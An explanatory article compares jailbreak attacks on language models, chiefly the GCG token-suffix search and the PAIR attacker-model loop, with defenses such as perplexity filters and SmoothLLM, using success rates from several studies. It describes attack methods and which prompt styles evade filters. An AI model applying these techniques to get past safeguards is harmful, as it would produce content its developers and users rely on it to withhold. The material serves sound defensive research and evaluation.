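# Why jailbreak defenses generalize unevenly across token-level and semantic attacks

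## Two kinds of jailbreak attack and how defenses are scored

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a language model to answer a request it would normally refuse. Language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, read text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. They write an answer one token at a time by computing a probability for every possible next token, picking one and adding it to the text. Training on text from across the internet gives a model knowledge that its developer doesn't want it to share, such as how to write malware. Developers therefore add safety training. In a common form, people or another model rate sample answers, and the developer adjusts the model to make highly rated answers more probable. After safety training, a model usually responds to a harmful request with a short refusal.

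Safety training leaves much of a model's harmful knowledge in place. It changes which answer is most probable for a given prompt, and a different prompt can often reverse that change. A defense is any measure that makes such a prompt harder to find or use. *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of 510 harmful requests, separates defenses around the model, such as input and output filters, from defenses that alter the model's own behavior, mostly by further training.

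Published defenses often stop one kind of jailbreak and let another through. A token-level attack searches over individual tokens, usually in a suffix added to the request, and often produces unreadable text. A semantic attack is a fluent prompt that uses its meaning or framing to get the model to comply. The standard token-level attack is an algorithm called GCG, and one of the best-known semantic attacks is PAIR. A defense usually relies on some property of the attacks its designers had in mind, and GCG and PAIR share very few properties.

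### GCG: a search over tokens

*Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduced Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG). The attack leaves the harmful request unchanged and only chooses the tokens of a suffix appended to it, which was 20 tokens long in the original experiments.

Zou and colleagues search for a suffix that raises the probability that the model's answer opens by agreeing to help, because a model that has begun by agreeing tends to comply. They use this proxy because harmfulness itself is a poor search target: many different answers would count as harmful, and the attacker wants a suffix that works for more than one request. The opening they aim for also restates the request. If the search rewarded only an agreeable first word, it could settle on a suffix that asks for something else, such as a joke, and the model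 would agree to that instead.

Write $x_{1:n}$ for the tokens of the prompt, suffix included, and $x^{\star}_{n+1:n+H}$ for the $H$ tokens of the desired opening. GCG looks for the suffix that makes this loss as small as possible:

$$\mathcal{L}(x_{1:n}) = -\log p(x^{\star}_{n+1:n+H} \mid x_{1:n})$$

A low loss means a high log-probability for the compliant opening.

The difficulty lies in the search. An attacker on an image classifier can nudge each pixel by a tiny amount, but a token is either one word-piece or another, with nothing in between. Trying every possible replacement at all 20 positions would take hundreds of thousands of runs of the model for a single change, since vocabularies hold tens of thousands of tokens. GCG uses the model's gradients, which estimate how the loss would respond to a change in the input, to decide which replacements are worth trying. Each step goes as follows:

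1. Compute the gradient of the loss at every suffix position, and keep the 256 replacement tokens there that look most likely to lower the loss.
2. Draw 512 single-token swaps at random from this pool, which holds 20 × 256 = 5,120 of them.
3. Run the model on all 512 altered prompts and measure the true loss of each.
4. Keep the best one and start again from it.

The third step is needed because the gradient gives only a linear approximation, which can be inaccurate for a change as large as swapping one token for another. This step also takes the most compute. Zou and colleagues ran 500 iterations with 512 evaluations each, so one suffix requires about 256,000 evaluations of the model.

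Small choices in this loop have large effects. AutoPrompt, an earlier method, differs from GCG mainly in choosing one position in advance at each step and trying replacements only there. AutoPrompt made Vicuna-7B, an open chat model with seven billion parameters, output an exact harmful string in 25% of cases, while GCG did so in 88%. The loss doesn't reward readable text, so the resulting suffixes usually look like gibberish. They have high perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is under a reference language model.

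The same gradient-guided search can optimize a suffix against several requests and models at once by adding up their losses. Zou and colleagues did this on open models, then tried the suffixes on commercial models whose gradients they could not see. At least one of their suffixes worked for 86.6% of requests on GPT-3.5, 46.9% on GPT-4 and 2.1% on Claude 2. Those are 2023 models, and *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) notes that the latest ones resist such suffixes better. *Did the LLM Answer the Question?* (2026) uses two successors to the method, I-GCG and SlotGCG, which keep the gradient-guided search.

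### PAIR: a search over wordings

Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement (PAIR) replaces the gradient with a second language model. Chao, Robey and colleagues (2023) define three roles in *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries*. The attacker is a model instructed to write prompts that will extract a given piece of harmful content. The target is the model under attack. The judge reads the prompt and the target's answer and decides whether the answer counts as a jailbreak.

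The attacker starts a run by writing a candidate prompt. The target answers, and the judge scores the answer. If the attack succeeds, the run stops. Otherwise the attacker receives the prompt, the answer and the score, comments on how its latest attempt compares with earlier ones, and writes a new prompt. The attacker has the full history of the run, while the target receives only the current prompt.

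Chao and colleagues gave the attacker one of three sets of instructions, built around role-play, logical appeal or an appeal to authority. They ran 30 conversations in parallel with at most three rounds in each, which limited the attack to 90 queries to the target. Against Vicuna-13B, a larger version of the model above, a successful jailbreak took ten queries on average, and the role-play instructions accounted for 82 of PAIR's 88 successful jailbreaks. Most successes came in the first or second round, and when runs went past 50 rounds the attacker got stuck repeating itself. Much of PAIR's strength seems to come from trying many different framings rather than from refining them.

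Comparing 90 queries with 256,000 somewhat exaggerates the difference, because a GCG query is one evaluation of the loss, while a PAIR query requires a 150-token answer, a call to the attacker and another to the judge. Running time is a fairer but still rough comparison. Chao and colleagues report that PAIR takes 34 seconds to find a jailbreak and GCG takes 1.8 hours on a high-end graphics processor.

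### Relatives of the two

Evaluations of defenses also often use two other attacks. *Tree of Attacks* (Mehrotra, Zampetakis and colleagues, 2023) introduces Tree of Attacks with Pruning (TAP), which extends PAIR by having the attacker write several variations per round and discarding the unpromising ones before they are sent to the target. *How Johnny Can Persuade LLMs to Jailbreak Them* (Zeng, Lin and colleagues, 2024) introduces persuasive adversarial prompts (PAP), in which a language model paraphrases a harmful request using one of 40 persuasion techniques from social science, such as citing an expert or telling a story.

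Two separate attacks are called AutoDAN. The one by Liu, Xu and colleagues (2023) is a genetic algorithm that starts from handwritten jailbreaks, recombines their sentences, swaps in synonyms, and keeps the variants with the lowest GCG loss. The one by Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) uses gradients as GCG does, but it writes the suffix from left to right and scores each candidate token on both how much it raises the probability of the compliant opening and how naturally it follows the preceding words.

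### Search and fluency are separate questions

A jailbreak attack can be both "optimization-based" and "semantic", although the literature often treats these as separate categories. "Optimization-based" describes how someone found the prompt, while "semantic" describes what the prompt looks like. For example, both attacks named AutoDAN use optimization to produce fluent text.

Researchers classify the same attack differently depending on whether they consider how it finds a prompt or how the prompt reads. Chao and colleagues call PAIR "prompt-level" and contrast it with token-level attacks like GCG. *MIXAT* (2025), which proposes a training method for defense, also classifies PAIR as prompt-level, along with TAP and AutoDAN. Zeng and colleagues list PAIR under optimization, alongside GCG, and Mazeika and colleagues call PAIR and TAP "LLM optimizers". All of these classifications are defensible,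 since PAIR searches for prompts and the prompts it produces read as ordinary prose.

The classification in an August 2026 audit is harder to defend. *Breaking the Assumptions* (Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy, 2026) groups PAIR and AutoDAN with GCG as token-level attacks, on the ground that all three produce statistically odd strings with the adversarial part confined to a compact region. Its evidence for the oddness is a perplexity measurement on GCG strings. But Liu and colleagues designed their AutoDAN specifically to get past perplexity filters, and PAIR's prompts are ordinary role-play and argument. The audit defines a semantic jailbreak as a fluent prompt, with perplexity in the normal range, that contains no short stretch of tokens whose removal would neutralize it. A typical PAIR prompt seems to fit that definition. So the claim that a defense "works on token-level attacks" can mean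 quite different things depending on which attacks are counted as token-level.

*Jailbreak Foundry* (Fang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a system that turns jailbreak papers into runnable code, classifies each attack by its search strategy and its carrier. The search strategy ranges from a single attempt to repeated updates using the target's replies, and the carrier is the way the attack packages the harmful request. *Guarding the Guardrails* (2025) also lists automated search methods separately from the persuasive or deceptive mechanisms that a prompt relies on. Reducing the carrier to whether the text is fluent gives a simple grid of search strategy against fluency.

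| | Unreadable or garbled text | Fluent text |
|---|---|---|
| **Search with feedback from a model** | GCG, I-GCG, SlotGCG | PAIR, TAP, both AutoDANs, attackers trained by reinforcement learning |
| **No such search** | Ciphers and other encodings, words drawn as ASCII art | PAP with a single rewrite, handwritten role-play prompts |

Every cell contains some attacks. The lower left holds tricks that disguise a request without any optimization, such as writing it in code or drawing its key word with keyboard characters. The upper right includes language models trained by reinforcement learning to write attack prompts, with a reward when a prompt succeeds. PAP is near a border between cells. *Did the LLM Answer the Question?* treats it as a one-shot attack, but Zeng and colleagues also ran a stronger version that performs a modest search, trying one persuasion technique after another for up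 to ten trials with a paraphraser they had trained on earlier successes.

For someone choosing a defense, the columns determine whether a filter on improbable text has anything to detect, while the rows relate to how much an attacker can gain from repeated access to the defended system. *BELLS-O* (2026), a benchmark for systems that screen prompts, sorts attacks by the row distinction and excludes both gradient-based and PAIR-style attacks because their prompts are tied to the particular target used to produce them.

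### What the attacker can see

How an attack searches depends on the attacker's access to the model. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three levels. With white-box access, the attacker has the model's parameters and can compute gradients. The other two levels are black-box, where the attacker can only send inputs. At one, the attacker receives the probabilities the model assigns to possible tokens, and at the most restricted level, only the finished text.

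GCG and Zhu and colleagues' AutoDAN need white-box access. The genetic AutoDAN doesn't use gradients but still needs token probabilities to compute its loss. PAIR, TAP and PAP need only the model's text output, which is all that ordinary customers of a commercial chatbot get.

An attacker without white-box access to a model can still run GCG on an open model and use the resulting suffix on the target, as Zou and colleagues did. This is called transfer, and it is less reliable than a direct attack. Chao and colleagues took prompts that had worked on Vicuna and sent them to GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. On GPT-4, PAIR's prompts succeeded 27% of the time and GCG's 4%. On GPT-3.5, PAIR's succeeded 52% of the time and GCG's 57%.

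### Attack success rate and the judge

Evaluations nearly always report an attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful test requests for which an attack obtains an answer that the judge counts as harmful. Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as Attack Success?*, reviewed 76 papers on red teaming, the practice of attacking a system to find its weaknesses, and found the measure in 66. Mazeika and colleagues define it for a single requested behavior $y$. If an attack produces test prompts $x_1, \dots, x_N$, the target $f$ turns each into an answer, and the judge $c$ returns 1 for a success and 0 otherwise, then

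$$\mathrm{ASR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} c(f(x_i), y)$$

Averaging over many requests gives the figure for a whole benchmark.

Suppose a researcher tests a defense on ten harmful requests. Without the defense, GCG gets a harmful answer to six of them and PAIR to five, so the ASRs are 60% and 50%. With the defense, GCG succeeds on none and PAIR on four. A paper that tests only GCG will report a fall from 60% to zero, while one that tests only PAIR will report a fall from 50% to 40%, so the same defense will look much more effective in the first paper.

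ASR also depends on whether successes are counted by request or by prompt. Suppose PAIR sent three prompts for each of the ten requests, and exactly one prompt worked for each of the four it broke. Its ASR is 40% counted by request and 13% (4 out of 30) counted by prompt. Both are correct, but attacks with several tries per request look much stronger when counted by request. Zou and colleagues' 86.6% for GPT-3.5 counts a request as broken if any one of several suffixes works. The best of the three short suffixes reached 47.4% on its own, and a longer one made by joining all three reached 79.6%.

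The judge can be a person, a rule or a model. The simplest rule searches the answer for stock refusal phrases and counts the attack as successful if it finds none. Other judges are classifiers trained to recognize unsafe text, or general language models instructed to grade the answer. Judges do not all measure the same thing. If a model asked for fake news produces an obvious joke, for example, the phrase-matching rule counts the attack as successful, but a human reader probably would not. Wan and colleagues compared eight automated judges on identical sets of answers to GCG prompts and got ASRs from 1.9% to 7.7%.

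All this makes ASRs from different papers hard to compare. Zou and colleagues report that GCG, optimized separately for each request, succeeds on 56% of requests against Meta's Llama-2-7B-Chat. Chao and colleagues ran the original GCG code on the same model, with the same number of steps and candidates, and report 2%. The two experiments used different requests and different judges. Mazeika and colleagues found that the length of the answer alone can change the ASR by up to 30% when the judge works by matching phrases. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) argues that many published conclusions about which system is safer, or which attack is stronger, rest on comparing ASRs that aren't comparable. Comparisons within one paper, where the requests, the target and the judge stay fixed, are much more reliable.

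### Static and adaptive evaluation

A defense can also look strong because it was tested on prompts found without access to it, which is called a static evaluation. Chao and colleagues evaluated two defenses this way, sending defended models the prompts that PAIR and GCG had found against undefended ones. An adaptive attack, by contrast, is designed or optimized against the specific defense being tested.

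Running an off-the-shelf algorithm directly against the defended system falls between the two. The search gets feedback from the defense, but nobody has adapted its objective or method to that defense. Nasr and colleagues consider this test insufficient, especially on a small budget. They want attackers who know how the defense works, change their strategy to counter it, and use considerable computing power. This reasoning comes from computer security, where designers assume that a serious adversary will learn how a protection works and plan around it.

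Static tests are still useful, and Pratap and colleagues deliberately use one. Their prompts come from public sources, and they assume the attacker does not know which defense is in place. A defense that fails under these conditions is unlikely to do better against a more determined attacker. Passing a static test supports a much weaker conclusion, because the attacker had no chance to respond to the defense. This is a particular problem with PAIR, in which an attacker model reads refusals and writes new prompts. When researchers reuse saved PAIR prompts, they test the defense against a fixed list, without the attacker model that would revise them.

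## How large the gap is in published comparisons

Chao and colleagues published an early measurement of the gap in the paper that introduced PAIR, using a static test of two defenses. A perplexity filter blocks any prompt whose perplexity is above a threshold. SmoothLLM makes several copies of the prompt, randomly changes some characters in each, and follows the majority of the model's answers. On Vicuna-13B, the perplexity filter cut GCG's ASR from 56% to 3% but PAIR's only from 88% to 81%. SmoothLLM cut GCG's from 56% to 5% and PAIR's from 88% to 39%.

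### Reading the PAIR paper's numbers

Chao and colleagues express these changes as relative drops. By that measure, SmoothLLM removes 91% of GCG's successes on Vicuna and 56% of PAIR's. In percentage points, the drops are nearly equal, at 51 and 49. The test set has 100 requests, so SmoothLLM protected about 50 of them from each attack, but PAIR had broken 32 more than GCG before the defense was applied. The relative drop is better for judging how well a defense handles a given kind of prompt, since it estimates the chance that the defense stops a prompt that used to work. For deciding whether to deploy the defense, the remaining success rate matters more, and it is 5% for GCG and 39% for PAIR. The choice of measure hardly matters for the perplexity filter, which lowered GCG's success rate by 53 points and PAIR's by 7.

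In several cells, the attack rarely succeeds even without a defense, so there is little for the defense to reduce. GCG, transferred from Vicuna, starts at 4% on GPT-4, and SmoothLLM's 75% relative drop there is a fall from four successful requests to one. On Llama-2, PAIR starts at 4% and GCG at 2%, and SmoothLLM reduces both to zero. Both are relative drops of 100%, but together they are based on only six successful attacks.

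PAIR's results on GPT-3.5 are harder to explain. The perplexity filter cut its success rate there from 51% to 17%. The filter evaluates only the prompt, and its threshold is the highest perplexity among the plain requests, so the target model shouldn't affect whether a given prompt is blocked. PAIR needed 33 queries per success on GPT-3.5 and only ten on Vicuna, so perhaps the prompts that worked on GPT-3.5 were more unusual. Some may also have failed on the second attempt for reasons unrelated to the filter. It is therefore risky to conclude from the Vicuna results that PAIR generally gets past perplexity filters.

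The defended figures probably understate what either attack could do because the test was static, and the judge probably lowers them further. Chao and colleagues chose Llama Guard, a safety classifier, as the judge because it rarely labels a harmless answer a jailbreak. But in a sample of 100 answers, it missed 47% of the jailbreaks that a majority of three human annotators had identified.

### Larger comparisons

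Four later studies cover many more attacks, defenses and models. *JailbreakRadar* (Chu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 attacks on nine models with 160 forbidden questions, using GPT-4-Turbo as the judge. It also tested eight external defenses, first individually and then together. With all eight, PAIR still succeeded on 16% of questions and TAP on 19%, while GCG fell to 2%. Without defenses, the strongest attack was LAA, which combines a handwritten template with a suffix found by random search. It succeeded on 87% of questions, but Prompt Guard, a single small classifier, reduced that to zero.

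*TeleAI-Safety* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) tested the most defenses, 29, but only on Vicuna-7B. It used 342 requests and scored the undefended attacks with 19 judges. Averaged over the 29 defenses, PAIR's success rate falls from 74% to 32% and GCG's from 58% to 15%. The drops are nearly equal, at 42 and 43 points, and PAIR remains more successful because it started from a higher rate. SmoothLLM shows much the same pattern on Vicuna-13B. Relative to the undefended rates, 20 of the 29 defenses cut GCG's success more, and the other nine cut PAIR's more.

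*PANDAGUARD* (Shen, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) covered the most models, 49, with 19 attacks and 100 requests. GPT-4o was the main judge, and an answer counted as a jailbreak only if it got the top score of 10. To make the attacks comparable, Shen and colleagues used one small model, Llama-3.1-8B, to produce the prompts for all attacks that involve a search. GCG is therefore a pure transfer attack on the other 48 models. Its average ASR without defenses is 4%, barely above the 3% for plain requests, and PAIR's is 8%.

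Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, use their Security Cube framework to test 13 attacks against five defenses on Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B, with requests from HarmBench. The attacker keeps revising its prompt while the defense is running, which is a harder test than resending saved prompts. They did not run GCG. The closest attack they tested is LLM-Adaptive, which also optimizes tokens to make the answer open by agreeing.

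The table gives ASRs in percent, before and after each defense. The middle attack column shows LAA for Chu and Chen, a similar attack called RandomSearch for Shen, and LLM-Adaptive for Xu. The figures for Xu are approximate because they combine a published relative reduction with a separately published undefended ASR. Among the defenses not yet described, erase-and-check deletes tokens from the prompt and runs a safety check on what remains. CircuitBreaker trains the model further, and Hidden State Guard examines the numbers the model computes internally while it reads the prompt.

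| Defense | Source | Target | GCG | Template plus searched suffix | PAIR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity filter | Chao and colleagues | Vicuna-13B | 56 → 3 | – | 88 → 81 |
| | Chu and colleagues | average | 57 → 9 | 87 → 87 | 64 → 64 |
| | Chen and colleagues | Vicuna-7B | 58 → 3 | 72 → 63 | 74 → 53 |
| | Shen and colleagues | average | 4 → 0 | 35 → 35 | 8 → 9 |
| SmoothLLM | Chao and colleagues | Vicuna-13B | 56 → 5 | – | 88 → 39 |
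| | Chen and colleagues | Vicuna-7B | 58 → 8 | 72 → 20 | 74 → 37 |
| | Shen and colleagues | average | 4 → 3 | 35 → 25 | 8 → 7 |
| Paraphrasing | Chen and colleagues | Vicuna-7B | 58 → 32 | 72 → 39 | 74 → 39 |
| | Shen and colleagues | average | 4 → 2 | 35 → 5 | 8 → 7 |
| Erase-and-check | Chu and colleagues | average | 57 → 46 | 87 → 6 | 64 → 33 |
| | Chen and colleagues | Vicuna-7B | 58 → 2 | 72 → 44 | 74 → 24 |
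| Prompt Guard | Chu and colleagues | average | 57 → 12 | 87 → 0 | 64 → 56 |
| | Chen and colleagues | Vicuna-7B | 58 → 2 | 72 → 69 | 74 → 1 |
| Llama Guard | Chu and colleagues | average | 57 → 38 | 87 → 50 | 64 → 46 |
| | Xu and colleagues | Mistral-7B | – | 91 → 1 | 80 → 60 |
| | Xu and colleagues | Llama-3-8B | – | 97 → 0 | 37 → 37 |
| CircuitBreaker | Xu and colleagues | Mistral-7B | – | 91 → 9 | 80 → 43 |
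| | Xu and colleagues | Llama-3-8B | – | 97 → 10 | 37 → 9 |
| Hidden State Guard | Xu and colleagues | Mistral-7B | – | 91 → 0 | 80 → 3 |
| | Xu and colleagues | Llama-3-8B | – | 97 → 0 | 37 → 1 |

The perplexity filter gives the most consistent result. In all four studies, it leaves GCG with a success rate below 10%, while PAIR loses between 0% and 28% of its successes. SmoothLLM also reduces GCG's success rate by a larger fraction than PAIR's in both studies where GCG's undefended rate was high enough to show a drop.

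### Which figures can be compared

Rows from different studies are hard to compare. Even the ASRs without a defense differ widely. On Llama-3.1-8B, GCG succeeds 48% of the time in Chu and colleagues' experiments and 4% of the time in Chen and colleagues'. On Vicuna-7B, TAP succeeds 74% and 25% of the time, respectively.

The choice of requests probably explains part of this. The models Chu and colleagues tested answered 42% of the questions without any attack, from 3% for illegal activities to 94% for "AI usage disclosure". Part of every ASR in that study therefore comes from questions that need no jailbreak, possibly including part of PAIR's remaining 16% under all eight defenses. Chen and colleagues kept only requests that major models refuse when asked directly.

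Comparisons within a row are safer, but some are still uneven. Chu and colleagues could run GCG on only five open models, so its average covers those five, while PAIR's covers all nine. PAIR did especially well on two of the other four, with 80% on GPT-4 and 92% on DeepSeek-V3. On the five shared models, undefended PAIR averages 53%, slightly below GCG's 57%. The defended figures are available only as averages, so some of the gap that remains under defense may come from the choice of models. In Shen and colleagues' rows, the GCG cells are useless for measuring a defense because the success rate starts at 4%, roughly the rate for plain requests, before falling to 0%.

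The rows for Prompt Guard contradict each other. In Chu and colleagues' experiments it stops all LAA attacks but few PAIR attacks, while in Chen and colleagues' it stops nearly all PAIR attacks but few LAA attacks. The difference in target models can't explain this, because Prompt Guard classifies the prompt before it reaches the target. The two teams may have set different thresholds or produced different prompts under the same attack names. Until someone reconciles the two results, neither is good evidence about which kind of attack Prompt Guard stops.

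The choice of judge can change the size of the gap as well as the measured success rates of both attacks. On undefended Vicuna-7B, PAIR's success rate ranged from 2% to 98% across Chen and colleagues' 19 judges, and GCG's ranged from 0% to 95%. Shen and colleagues compared GPT-4o with a rule that checks the start of the answer for refusal phrases. Averaged across models, the success rates under the rule were 75% for PAIR and 28% for GCG, a gap of 47 points. Under GPT-4o they were 6% and 2%. The rule probably overstates PAIR's success in particular, because PAIR's rewriting can make a request mild enough that the model answers it without providing anything harmful.

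### Fluent attacks that defenses do stop

Some fluent attacks fail against Chu and colleagues' eight defenses. AIM, a handwritten role-play prompt that circulated online, reads as ordinary English. The perplexity filter leaves its success rate unchanged at 62%, but Prompt Guard reduces it to zero. The same happens to Liu and colleagues' AutoDAN, which starts at 70%. Chu and colleagues argue that such attacks all derive from a small stock of known prompts, so their outputs are similar enough for a classifier to recognize. PAIR, TAP and DrAttack instead write new text for each request. DrAttack, which disguises a request with harmless-looking synonyms, still succeeds 36% of the time against the full set of defenses, more than any other attack.

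An attack called COLD needs access to the model's internals, as GCG does, but produces more natural text. The perplexity filter cuts GCG's success rate from 57% to 9% but leaves COLD's unchanged at 45%. Under all eight defenses, COLD's success rate is 17%, about the same as PAIR's, despite COLD's white-box access. Against these defenses, how the prompt reads and how closely it resembles prompts already in circulation seem to matter more than how the attacker found it.

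In Shen and colleagues' data, RandomSearch and PastTense show a clearer contrast than GCG and PAIR because their initial success rates are high enough to fall noticeably. RandomSearch starts at 35%, and PastTense, which only restates the request in the past tense, starts at 20%. Paraphrasing cuts RandomSearch to 5% and PastTense to 15%, which is the usual gap between an optimized string and a change of wording. The perplexity filter does not produce this gap, leaving RandomSearch at 35% and lowering PastTense to 16%. Token-level attacks such as RandomSearch may pass the filter when a long, readable template surrounds the odd suffix, because the filter averages over the whole prompt. This would also explain why LAA passes untouched in Chu and colleagues' tests.

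### Where the gap shrinks or reverses

In Chu and colleagues' results, erase-and-check reverses the gap, lowering PAIR by 31 points and GCG by only 11. This is surprising because deleting tokens should help most when the attack is confined to a few of them. Chen and colleagues found the opposite, with GCG falling to 2% and PAIR to 24%, so the reversal may depend on the safety check or another implementation detail.

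Chen and colleagues have a reversal of their own in IBProtector, which limits how much information from the prompt reaches the model. It leaves GCG at 42% and PAIR at 14%. Another input defense, RA-LLM, leaves both attacks at 3% or less. More interesting are the five defenses in their set that change the model's parameters. Four of these cut PAIR by a larger fraction than GCG:

- Backdoor Alignment leaves PAIR at 19% and GCG at 22%.
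- Safety-Tuned LLaMAs leaves them at 17% and 15%.
- C-advipo, a form of adversarial training (training on attacked versions of requests), leaves both at 26%.
- Layer-AdvPatcher leaves them at 47% and 46%, so it closes the gap mostly by failing against both.

This fits the idea that the gap is widest for defenses that depend on what a prompt looks like, but the evidence is weak because it comes from one small, easily attacked model.

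Xu and colleagues' results show how much CircuitBreaker's effect can depend on the target model. On Llama-3-8B, it reduces the success rates of LLM-Adaptive and PAIR to 10% and 9%, but on Mistral-7B, LLM-Adaptive still succeeds about 9% of the time and PAIR 43%. PAP reverses the usual order on Llama-3-8B, where CircuitBreaker removes 96% of PAP's successes and 90% of LLM-Adaptive's.

Hidden State Guard comes closest to eliminating the gap on both models, keeping PAIR's ASR at 3% or below. But it prevents only 32% and 46% of otherwise successful attacks by ActorBreaker, which builds up to its request over several turns. A defense can therefore close the gap between token-level and semantic attacks that use a single prompt but remain much weaker against multi-turn attacks. Llama Guard has the widest gap in Xu and colleagues' tests. It stops nearly all LLM-Adaptive prompts on both models but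 doesn't reduce PAIR's ASR at all on Llama-3-8B.

Some defenses make a model easier to attack. Pratap and colleagues found that SmoothLLM raised the success rate of semantic attacks on Microsoft's Phi-4 by 14%. A comparison that reports only an average over models would not show a result like this.

### Newer models

Most of the defended figures above come from open models with 7 to 13 billion parameters, several of them released in 2023. Recent papers can also test older models. For *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses*, Niloy and Rahaman (2026) generated their data on November 1, 2026, using seven open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, such as Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B. They tested five families of prompts, including role-play, hypothetical framing and obfuscation (codes, ciphers and altered spelling), but ran neither GCG nor PAIR, so their study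 can't measure the gap.

Comparing defenses by name can be misleading. Niloy and Rahaman's "perplexity filter" does not compute perplexity. It scores a prompt on special characters, signs of encoding and mixtures of alphabets, and it had no effect on either of the two models they defended. Paraphrasing cut the attack success rate (ASR) on Llama-3.1-8B from 45% to 5% but raised it on Mistral-7B from 50% to 60%. Each figure comes from only 20 prompts, so the rise on Mistral is a difference of two answers. The judge for these tests was a list of refusal phrases that recognized only straight apostrophes. In the main experiment, it counted at least 49 of Llama-3.1-8B's refusals as successful jailbreaks because they contained curly apostrophes. The same error could explain part of the large improvement on that model.

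For larger commercial models, the published figures mostly describe attacks with no added defense. "Undefended" is a loose word here, because a commercial model usually comes with its developer's own safeguards. Chen and colleagues found that some of their attack prompts triggered the content moderation around such models. Xu and colleagues tested models released up to 2025, and in several of them a gap appears before any researcher adds a defense:

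| Target | LLM-Adaptive | PAIR | PAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 0% | 16.5% | 10% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 5% | 14% | 15% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0% | 54.5% | 33.5% |
| Qwen2.5-Max | 0% | 47.5% | 61.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 99% | 54% | 63.5% |
| Qwen3-235B | 95% | 80% | 66% |

LLM-Adaptive has almost stopped working on the first four models, but the semantic attacks still work. DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B show the opposite pattern, so release year alone doesn't explain the difference. Developers seem to have blocked LLM-Adaptive in some models but not others.

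Success rates also vary widely among semantic attacks. Chen and colleagues report that PAIR succeeds on 14% of requests against GPT-5 and TAP on 56%. Against OpenAI's o1 the order reverses, with PAIR at 52% and TAP at 10%, even though TAP extends PAIR. An evaluation that uses only one of them to represent all semantic attacks could reach very different conclusions depending on the choice.

An ASR also doesn't measure how useful the harmful answer is. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) discusses earlier work that measured a "jailbreak tax" on mathematics and biology questions. The tax is the share of its task performance that a model loses when an attack gets it to comply. In that work, rewriting attacks such as PAIR and TAP reduced the model's performance by over 90%, while some other jailbreaks barely reduced it. An ASR of 39% for PAIR may therefore represent less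 usable harm than the same ASR for an attack that leaves the request intact. In the 2026 paper's newer experiments on frontier models, the tax shrank substantially as the target model became more capable.

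## Defenses that filter, edit or rewrite the prompt

Perplexity filters, SmoothLLM, Erase-and-Check and defenses that use a language model to reword the prompt all act on the prompt, so a developer can add them to a finished model without retraining it. They all rely on properties of GCG's output that fluent jailbreaks mostly lack. A GCG suffix is improbable as text, stops working after small changes, occupies one continuous stretch of the prompt, and adds nothing to the meaning of the request.

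### Perplexity filters

A perplexity filter runs a reference language model over the prompt and measures how well that model predicts each token from the ones before it. For a prompt $x$ of $n$ tokens,

$$\mathrm{PPL}(x) = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\log P(x_t \mid x_{<t})\right)$$

Alon and Kamfonas, as cited by Pratap and colleagues, found that nearly 90% of GCG strings have a perplexity above 1,000. In *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023) set the threshold of a perplexity filter at the highest perplexity of any plain prompt in a standard set of harmful requests. With five open models as the reference, at most 1% of GCG prompts passed the filter.

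Readable text around an unreadable suffix lowers the score, because the score is an average. Suppose a 20-token request has a perplexity of 50 and a 20-token suffix has one of 20,000. Together they score 1,000. If the attacker adds 360 tokens of ordinary text with a perplexity of 50, the whole prompt scores only about 67. Jain and colleagues also tested a windowed filter, which scores ten tokens at a time and flags the prompt if any window is too improbable. Adding text elsewhere in the prompt doesn't help an attacker much against this filter.

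Both versions also refuse some normal instructions. On a set of these, the plain filter refused 6% on average and the windowed filter 9%, or 11% and 15% with Vicuna as the reference model. Jain and colleagues considered these rates too high for a filter used alone, and suggested passing flagged prompts to another defense instead of refusing them.

The more basic limitation is that perplexity depends on wording and has little to do with intent. *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* (2024) reports GPT-2 perplexities of 137 for "This film is good" and 237 for "This film is bad", although the sentences mean opposite things. Misspelling the last word of the first sentence as "goodd" raises its perplexity to 1,045. A threshold of 1,000 would block the harmless misspelled sentence but let through a harmful request in good English.

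As COLD's results suggested, an optimized attack also gets past the filter if its output is fluent. *Logit-Gap Steering* (2025) tested a perplexity threshold of 1,000 on several kinds of optimized suffix, and the filter stopped GCG but missed the more natural-looking ones. Google's *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) found the same split when attackers hid instructions in an email for the model to read. Perplexity thresholds worked extremely well against an attack that produces unreadable tokens and poorly against one that produces readable text. A threshold low enough to catch fluent attacks would also block ordinary prompts, because both score in the same range.

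### SmoothLLM: random edits and a vote

Robey, Wong and colleagues (2023), in *SMOOTHLLM*, start from the observation that GCG suffixes are fragile. Their defense works as follows:

1. Make $N$ copies of the prompt and change $q$ percent of the characters in each at random. The edits can replace scattered characters, replace one continuous patch or insert new characters.
2. Send every copy to the model, and have a judge decide whether each answer is a jailbreak.
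3. Take a majority vote, and return a random answer from the winning side. A tie counts as safe.

If most of the edited copies of the prompt produce jailbreaks, SmoothLLM returns one of the harmful answers, even though its judge labeled that answer harmful. The defense therefore works only if the edits break the attack in at least half of the copies.

To calculate how often that happens, Robey and colleagues assume that the suffix is $k$-unstable. This means that the jailbreak fails if $k$ or more of the suffix's characters change and works otherwise. Let the prompt have $L$ characters, $b$ of them in the suffix, and let SmoothLLM edit $r$ characters by random replacement. The probability $\alpha$ that the edits in one copy break the attack is then approximately

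$$\alpha \approx \sum_{j=k}^{\min(r,\,b)} \frac{\binom{b}{j}\binom{L-b}{r-j}}{\binom{L}{r}}$$

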